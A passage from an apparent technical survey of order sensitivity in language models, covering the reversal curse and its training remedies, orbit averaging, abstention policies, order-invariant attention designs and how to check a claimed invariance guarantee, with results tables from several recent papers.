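| Who is the father of B? | A | Same | Reverse |
| B is the son of whom? | A | Inverse | Reverse |

With suitable amounts of training, the models answered more than 95% of questions like the second correctly, so they had learned what "son" implies. They did far worse on questions that start from B, even when the question used the same word as the training sentence. The gap was about as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", which need no inverse word. This is good evidence that direction was the main problem.

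The study used template sentences and mostly single training runs, and it didn't test the reversal gap in a model already trained on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when training included both orders, but they showed this with facts about people's jobs. There were only 300 jobs and up to a million possible names, so the comparison changes the kind of fact as well as the training order.

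### Training remedies

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained each model on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" becomes "*A Journey Through Time* directed Daphne Barrington", which makes the model predict the name from the film, though it isn't meant as an English statement. This differs from the backward models used to measure how predictable text is, which read only reversed text. With the same compute, models trained on both directions did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones. With the same original data, they also did better on standard tasks, though this meant training on twice as many tokens.

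Ma and colleagues tried to avoid using reversed facts. Their "identity bridge" adds statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", to the training data. These statements require a positive weight from each name to itself. Filling in the reverse weight now lowers the norm from 2.24 to 2 (second row of the norm table), so training tends to fill it in.

In a real language model, the remedy worked only partly. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly paired couples, and its accuracy on reverse questions rose from about zero to about 50%. Plain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect. To get the improvement, the researchers had to rephrase them as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times. The rephrased statement is true of any married woman, so it adds no fact, but it trains the model to answer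 "Alice" when asked for the wife of a man who is described but not named, which is close to the reverse question.

The model also learned a shortcut from these statements. Because they always repeat a name that is already in the question, it sometimes answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. This is a serious limitation because full names are usually longer than three tokens.

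### Models that use context on both sides

BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the text before and after them. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found that BERT did not show the reversal curse. Masked diffusion models train in a similar way but can also write text, by filling in a row of masks over several steps.

It may seem obvious why this helps. If training hides A in "A is B", the model has to predict A from B, which is what the reverse question asks for. But Jeon and colleagues point out that in training the gap comes before B, and in the reverse question it comes after B. Something has to carry the learning from one arrangement to the other. In a one-layer model, B's support for the answer A is

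α × Y

where Y is the stored strength of the link from B to A, and α is the share of attention that the gap gives to B. With RoPE or ALiBi, which keep position out of the values, position affects α but not Y. Suppose Y is 6, and the gap gives B half of its attention in the trained arrangement and 30% in the other. The support is then 3 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, which may still be enough.

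Learned absolute position embeddings mix position into the values, so a link learned in one order should transfer less well to the reverse order. Jeon and colleagues confirmed this with one-layer models that learned pairs of letters in one order. In sequences of ten tokens, accuracy in the reverse order was 11.5% with learned absolute positions, 43.1% with RoPE and 99.8% with ALiBi, while a left-to-right model scored zero.

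They then fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three left-to-right models on facts in one direction. This is how often the models answered the reverse questions correctly:

| Facts in training | Diffusion models (lower and higher score) | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Qwen-3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3%, 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Child, then parent | 43.7%, 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
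| T-REx (general facts) | 35.0%, 81.5% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The diffusion models did much better, but they still failed about half of the family questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists several explanations that researchers have proposed for such failures, including names split into several tokens and relations that appear mostly in one direction in the training data. The family facts come from the 2023 celebrity test, so some correct answers may reflect what the models learned before fine-tuning.

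#### One shared fact or two stored directions?

A person who knows that Alice is married to Bob presumably uses the same piece of knowledge to say who Alice's spouse is and who Bob's is. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* questions whether masked training produces anything like that. The paper compares BERT with Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model fine-tuned for the study on passages that each appeared first with some words hidden and then in full. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. On comparisons between nonsense words, the scores were 60.2% and 16.7%, so BERT also has trouble with reversal in some settings.

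When the researchers never hid A during training, accuracy on the reverse question fell to zero in every dataset where they tried this. The models needed practice in predicting A, and hiding only B or the relation was not enough. The researchers also compared a model's internal state when it was about to complete a fact with its state when it was about to complete the reverse. If both drew on one shared fact, the two states should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, but they weren't clearly closer. A linear classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to certain other facts.

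This evidence has limits. The distances are averages over 20 facts, and the classifier could only detect linear patterns. The two states also lead to different answers, so they could differ even if the underlying knowledge were shared.

The theory of Jeon and colleagues allows the two directions to be stored separately, even though they write of "shared" storage. In their model, the weight from B to A is used for two arrangements of the same question, but the weight from A to B is separate. Masked training strengthens both weights because it hides each name in turn. If training never hides A, the weight from B to A is not trained, which would explain the zero scores.

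Changing a fact would be a more direct test than comparing internal states. If a model stores one fact for both directions, retraining it to say that Alice's husband is Carl should also change its answer about Carl's wife. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes an earlier benchmark for left-to-right models in which such edits could succeed in the forward direction without changing the reverse answer.

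### Testing a current model

The newest left-to-right model in these experiments, Qwen-3.5 4B, is far smaller than the leading commercial models. Jeon and colleagues included it to see whether a model built for reasoning avoids the reversal curse, but they limited its answers to 32 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. They showed that the model couldn't recall the facts directly, but reasoning might still have helped.

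Asking a frontier model about well-known facts can't show whether it can infer "B is A" from "A is B". Texts on the web often state a famous fact in both orders, sometimes in the same paragraph, so a correct answer may only mean that the training data included the reverse. Tom Cruise's mother is now an especially bad example, because the 2023 paper includes the reverse question and its answer. Rare facts are more informative. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts appear so rarely that many will occur in only one order. But a failure on a rare fact may also mean that the model never learned it, so the tester has to check the forward direction too, in a separate conversation.

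The reliable method is still to fine-tune the model on invented facts, if the provider allows it. The names should be new, since the 2023 data have been public for years. The tester should switch off web search, add some one-way relations as a control, and ask every question with and without written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can answer a reversed question using only facts stored in the forward direction. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, for example, it could list famous actors, recall each one's mother and stop when the mother's name matches.

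## After a failed test: averaging, redesign and retraining

The remedies for the reversal curse change what a model has learned. When a model fails a permutation test, the prompt already contains the information needed to answer, so easier remedies are available. The tester can publish the flip rate and leave the model unchanged, have the model abstain when its answers disagree, or average its answers over several orders. With access to the weights, the tester can also redesign how the model handles order, or retrain it.

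### Averaging over an orbit

To average over an orbit, the tester runs the model on every version of the input, maps each answer back to the original content and takes the mean:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ ρ(g)⁻¹ f(g·x)

The sum runs over all transformations g in the group G, and |G| is how many there are. The output f(x) has to be something that can be averaged, such as a list of probabilities. The averaged model f̄ is exactly equivariant, however erratic f is. The proof starts from an input that someone has already changed by h:

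1. By definition, f̄(h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ ρ(g)⁻¹ f(gh·x).
2. Write k for gh. As g runs through the whole group once, so does k, so the sum can run over k instead.
3. Since g = kh⁻¹, ρ(g)⁻¹ is equal to ρ(h)ρ(k)⁻¹.
4. Every term now begins with ρ(h), which can move in front of the sum. What remains is the average for x, so f̄(h·x) = ρ(h)f̄(x).

Suppose a model has to say whether Jupiter or Mars is larger:

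| Order | Letter A | Letter B | Jupiter | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Jupiter, B. Mars | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| A. Mars, B. Jupiter | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Average after mapping back | | | 65% | 35% |

The model picks A both times, so its answer flips from Jupiter to Mars. Averaging gives Jupiter 65% and Mars 35%, whichever order the user starts with. A majority vote would tie, because it ignores how much probability the model gave each answer. Averaging a DNA model's predictions for the two strands is the same method with an orbit of size two.

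### Rotations do not cover every order

Step 2 of the proof works only for changes that belong to the group. Averaging over rotations therefore makes the result invariant under rotations, but not necessarily under other reorderings. The 24 orders of four options fall into six sets of four, and rotating an order always gives an order in the same set.

Suppose a model always picks the option after Mars, or the first option if Mars comes last. It picks Jupiter in all four rotations of Mars, Jupiter, Venus, Saturn, but Venus in all four rotations of Mars, Venus, Jupiter, Saturn. Averaging over rotations doesn't change the model's answers, which still depend on the order of the options.

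Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured this effect in two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,200 four-option questions each. They averaged over the four rotations of the original order and, separately, over the four rotations of the reversed order. The two averages gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Without averaging, a single order from each set gave different answers in 42% and 28% of cases, so averaging over rotations removed only about half of the disagreement.

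### How many orders are enough?

When an orbit is too large to run in full, the tester has to average over a sample. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that with m versions drawn at random, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

relative error ≤ (8/3) √( ln(|G|/δ) / m )

The relative error is the typical distance between the sampled average and the full average, divided by the typical distance between a single answer and the full average. For a relative error of one half and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 1,290 versions of a graph with 20 nodes, a tiny fraction of its relabellings. For four options it gives 176, far more than the 24 possible orders. The bound is therefore useful only for very large orbits, and even there it overestimates the number of versions needed. In Tahmasebi and Weber's measurements, the relative error was close to 1/√m for every size of graph, so 16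 versions would leave about a quarter of the variation.

They also prove that repeating the original order can't replace reordering. Two models can behave identically on the original order and differently on all the others, so no number of repeats can determine the average over the orbit. When Qwen2.5-7B counted the links in graphs with 24 nodes, a majority vote over 16 runs of the original version was right for 81% of graphs, and a vote over 16 rewritten versions was right for 92% (95% interval for the gain: 3.8 to 18.4 points). With reordered options on ARC-Challenge, the gain was only 2.6 points.

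Averaging over more versions doesn't always help. Tahmasebi and Weber split the final error into the mistakes of the fully averaged model, near ties that a small sampling error can change, and the sampling error itself. Only the sampling error shrinks as the number of versions grows. If a model gives the same wrong answer for most versions, a vote makes things worse, as happened with the bias towards reporting cycles. On small graphs without a cycle, a single run was wrong 48% of the time and a vote over the orbit was wrong 62% of the time. Across 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, rewriting was significantly better than repeating in 24 and significantly worse in 3.

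### More orders or more precise weights?

People who run a model on their own computer can also save effort by storing its weights in fewer bits. Khan and colleagues asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on bits or on extra orders. They measured cost by the amount of weight data that the computer reads, with one run at 16 bits costing 1. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Weights | One order: cost | One order: accuracy | Four rotations: cost | Four rotations: accuracy |
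|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.00 | 49.4% | 4.00 | 54.8% |
| 6 bits | 0.39 | 51.2% | 1.56 | 55.9% |
| 4 bits | 0.27 | 35.1% | 1.06 | 47.8% |

Averaging helped the 4-bit model most, but four orders at 4 bits still gave lower accuracy than one order at 16 bits, for slightly more money. In ten comparisons per model at roughly equal cost, using more bits did better seven times and averaging over extra orders did better twice. Khan and colleagues recommend 6-bit weights, with any remaining budget spent on up to four orders. They can't explain why 6 bits scored higher than 16, and don't claim that rounding improves a model. They simulated only the simplest way of rounding weights. Better methods lose less accuracy at 4 bits, which would make extra orders more attractive.

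### Abstaining, voting and changing the prompt

Paruchuri and colleagues compared several policies on the answers they had already collected from two Gemini models, averaged over 26 combinations of model, dataset and kind of reordering:

| Policy | Runs per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 62.9% |
| Abstain if two runs disagree | 2 | 64.8% of answered questions |
| Majority of three | 3 | 64.8% |
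| Majority of six | 6 | 64.0% |

Abstaining left about 20% of questions unanswered. If these count as wrong, accuracy falls to about 59%, below that of a single run, so abstaining makes sense only if a person or another system takes over the unanswered questions. Two runs also fail to detect many unstable items. On text questions, they detected between 47% and 80% of the items whose answers changed across six orders.

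The researchers also had the models restate the evidence in a standard form before answering. The effect on flip rates depended on the model and the material:

| Dataset | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (medical text) | 0.30 → 0.18 | 0.26 → 0.30 |
| MathVision (maths with pictures) | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.35 |

Even the one improvement is uncertain, because each figure comes from only 50 or 100 items. In the same-order comparison, Pro's flip rate on MedXpertQA was 0.20 without any remedy, so the starting rate of 0.30 may have been unusually high. Adding a step that reconciled several passes raised Pro's rate from 0.18 back to 0.29. With a short note in the prompt about the order of the material, flip rates rose by 2 points on average across five models. A larger reasoning budget cut Pro's rate on MedXpertQA from 0.41 to 0.28 but made almost no difference on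 the easier MMLU-Pro.

#### Abstaining when answers don't follow a change of names

A model that ignores the documents in its prompt and answers from memory will usually pass a reordering test. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an equivariance test that can expose such a model. They replace the names in the question and the documents with invented ones, map the model's answer back to the original names, and check whether it matches the original answer. They do this with three sets of invented names, and the model abstains unless at least two of the three answers match. For example, if the documents don't name the head of Procter & Gamble, a model may recall a name from training, but it can't do so for an invented company.

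With Twin Worlds, GPT-5.1 abstained on 70% of the questions in FaithEval, where the evidence doesn't support an answer, compared with 5% with ordinary prompting. It abstained on only 0.3% of the questions in HotpotQA, where the documents usually contain the answer. A competing method that judges whether the evidence is sufficient abstained about as often on FaithEval, but it also abstained on half of the questions in MIRAGE, compared with 0.5% for Twin Worlds. The same rule works for permutations if the tester reorders the documents instead of renaming people and companies, but it then no longer detects answers from memory.

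### Designs that ignore order

Attention has no built-in order without position information and a causal mask, so developers can make a model ignore the order of chosen parts by changing both. For the planet question, one such design works as follows:

1. The question keeps its normal position identifiers, for example 1 to 8.
2. Every option starts at position 9, so the options share identifiers.
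3. The mask lets each option's tokens attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to the other options.
4. The text after the options starts beyond the end of the longest one and can attend to everything before it.

The model then computes the same internal rows for Jupiter wherever Jupiter is listed. When it processes the final text, it takes a weighted average over the same set of rows whatever the order of the list, so the answer can't change, apart from rounding.

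Set-Based Prompting (2024) applies this design to a trained model without retraining it. PINE (2024) also works without retraining, but it lets documents attend to each other in both directions and assigns their positions by how much attention they receive rather than by their place in the prompt. This removes the dependence on document order but requires extra computation. Paruchuri and colleagues found little or no benefit from a simplified version of PINE. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) give a model a new mask and new position encodings for sets, then train it. They prove that the resulting model is invariant, and report that it is at least as accurate as the original and has the same running time.

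These guarantees cover only the parts that the developer has marked as a set. The order of words within an option still matters, as it should, and so does the order of anything outside the set. Option letters that stay in place break the guarantee, because moving an option can turn "B. Jupiter" into "C. Jupiter", which changes its text. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore removed the letters and scored the text of each option. This step alone raised the share of questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered the same way in every order from 17% to 61%. Shared positions and blocked attention raised it to 95%.

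#### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Cheng and colleagues tested three small multimodal models by reordering options, images or worked examples, or by swapping the image and the question. These are averages over all models and datasets:

| | Mean accuracy | All-orders accuracy | Same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.3% | 53.3% | 73.2% |
| New design, no training | 63.3% | 62.5% | 97.4% |
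| New design, after training | 66.2% | 65.6% | 98.2% |

The average in the second row is unchanged because LLaVA's loss of 3.6 points was offset by gains for the other two models. Blocking attention between parts of the input is especially harmful when interpreting one part depends on another. When attention was blocked between image and question, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on one dataset fell from 79% to 56%, and allowing attention in both directions restored it to 80%. The figures in the table use two-way attention between image and question.

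During training, the redesigned copy learned to reproduce the original model's probabilities on about 1,600 questions, all in their original order. It didn't need training on other orders because the design already handled them.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, compared eight remedies on one model. Decision models read a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. The table shows some of the results, averaged over seven datasets. The drop is mean accuracy minus all-orders accuracy:

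| Remedy | Mean accuracy | Drop in points | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 |
| Correct for the model's general preference for each place | 67.9% | 12.5 | 1 |
| Train four times on the data, reshuffling the options | 67.7% | 9.5 | 1 |
| Train four times on the data, options in fixed order | 67.1% | 14.2 | 1 |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 |
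| Encode each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Shared positions and blocked attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 1 |
| Shared positions and blocked attention, with training | 67.9% | 0 | 1 |

Correcting for a general preference didn't help, which suggests that the model reacted to order differently from one question to the next. Shared positions with blocked attention did best overall. This method removed the drop, but the model lost 1.1 points without retraining and none with it. These results come from one family of models and one training recipe, so the number of points lost may differ elsewhere.

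### Training with shuffled options

Shuffling the options during training is the simplest way to teach a model that their order is irrelevant, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn this. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the drop was only about one point smaller with shuffling than in the untreated model. Between the two versions trained for four rounds, with and without shuffling, the difference was 4.7 points. Repeated training on the same data apparently made the model more sensitive to order, and shuffling helped mostly by offsetting that increase.

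Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, ran the same kind of control with Laya, another decision model. They fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples and tested it on 951 questions:

| Version | Flip rate | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned, options in fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned, options shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned, shared positions and blocked attention | 0.5% | 86.0% |

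Of the 18.6-point drop in order dependence, 14.4 points occurred without any shuffling, probably because the model became much better at the task and had fewer uncertain answers to change. Shuffling accounts for the other 4.2 points, although the paper's subtitle attributes most of the drop to shuffled fine-tuning. The accuracy figures also need caution, since a language model wrote and labeled the training and test questions, and the researchers discarded any item on which it gave inconsistent answers.

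Shuffling the training data can make a model fully invariant on a narrow task. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a tiny transformer from scratch to count the links in a graph. When every training graph was in a standard format, the model was right on 85% of rewritten graphs, and averaging over 16 versions raised this to 99.5%. When the training graphs came in random versions, the model became invariant and averaging brought no further improvement. But a general language model receives far more kinds of lists than any training set can include in shuffled form.

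### A flip rate of zero is no proof of quality

The decision model that encoded each option without the question never flipped, but its accuracy was 7.4 points lower than the untreated model's. It did particularly badly on questions such as "Which of these is not a planet?", because its encoding of each option could not depend on the question.

Sorting the options alphabetically before every request also reaches zero, with even less compute, but it hides the position bias from the test without removing it. The model always receives Jupiter, Mars, Saturn, Venus, whatever order the user chose. If it tends to pick the first option, it will get this question right every time, but only because Jupiter comes first in the alphabet.

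Less stable models can also be more useful. Liu and colleagues compared their own 4-billion-parameter model, whose answers never change with the order, with d3-mini, a slightly larger model that gives different answers in 5.9% of pairs of orders. The stable model scored 74.3% on both mean accuracy and all-orders accuracy, while d3-mini scored 78.9% and 72.7%. Someone who asks each question once, in an arbitrary order, will get more right answers from d3-mini. The stable model may be the better choice when the order must not decide the outcome, as in a system that ranks job applicants.

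### Checking a claimed guarantee

A proof of invariance assumes exact arithmetic and correct software. Cheng and colleagues checked their design on 75 four-option questions, each in all 24 orders, with LLaVA. The last column shows how far the options' probabilities in one order were from their average over all orders, added up over the four options:

| Design and number format | Same answer in every order | Difference in probabilities |
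|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, BFloat16 | 49.3% | 0.16 |
| Ordinary, Float32 | 48.0% | 0.16 |
| Shared positions, BFloat16 | 93.3% | 0.017 |
| Shared positions, Float32 | 100% | 0.0000008 |
| Shared positions, BFloat16, fixed order of calculation | 100% | 0 |

Reordering the options also changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and in BFloat16 the rounding differences were large enough to change the invariant model's answers to 5 of the 75 questions. Using Float32 made these differences negligible, and doing the additions in a fixed order removed them. Neither change helped the ordinary model, because its sensitivity to option order comes from its design. The invariant model answered only 38.7% of these questions correctly.

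Anyone with access to a model's weights can run a similar check:

1. Choose options of different lengths, since a mistake in the shared positions may not show up when all lengths are equal.
2. Compare the probabilities in many orders, not just the final answers, because a small fault may change the probabilities without changing the winner.
3. Repeat the test in Float32, as with a failed position-shift test, to tell rounding from a real fault.
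4. Run the ordinary model through the same code. If its probabilities don't change either, the code probably isn't reordering anything.
5. Swap two words within an option. The probabilities should change, which confirms that the model is reading the text.

Separators often cause faults. If every option except the last ends in a line break, moving the last option changes its text, so Cheng and colleagues treat the line break as part of the option. With a commercial model, the tester can usually compare only the answers, so small faults may go unnoticed.
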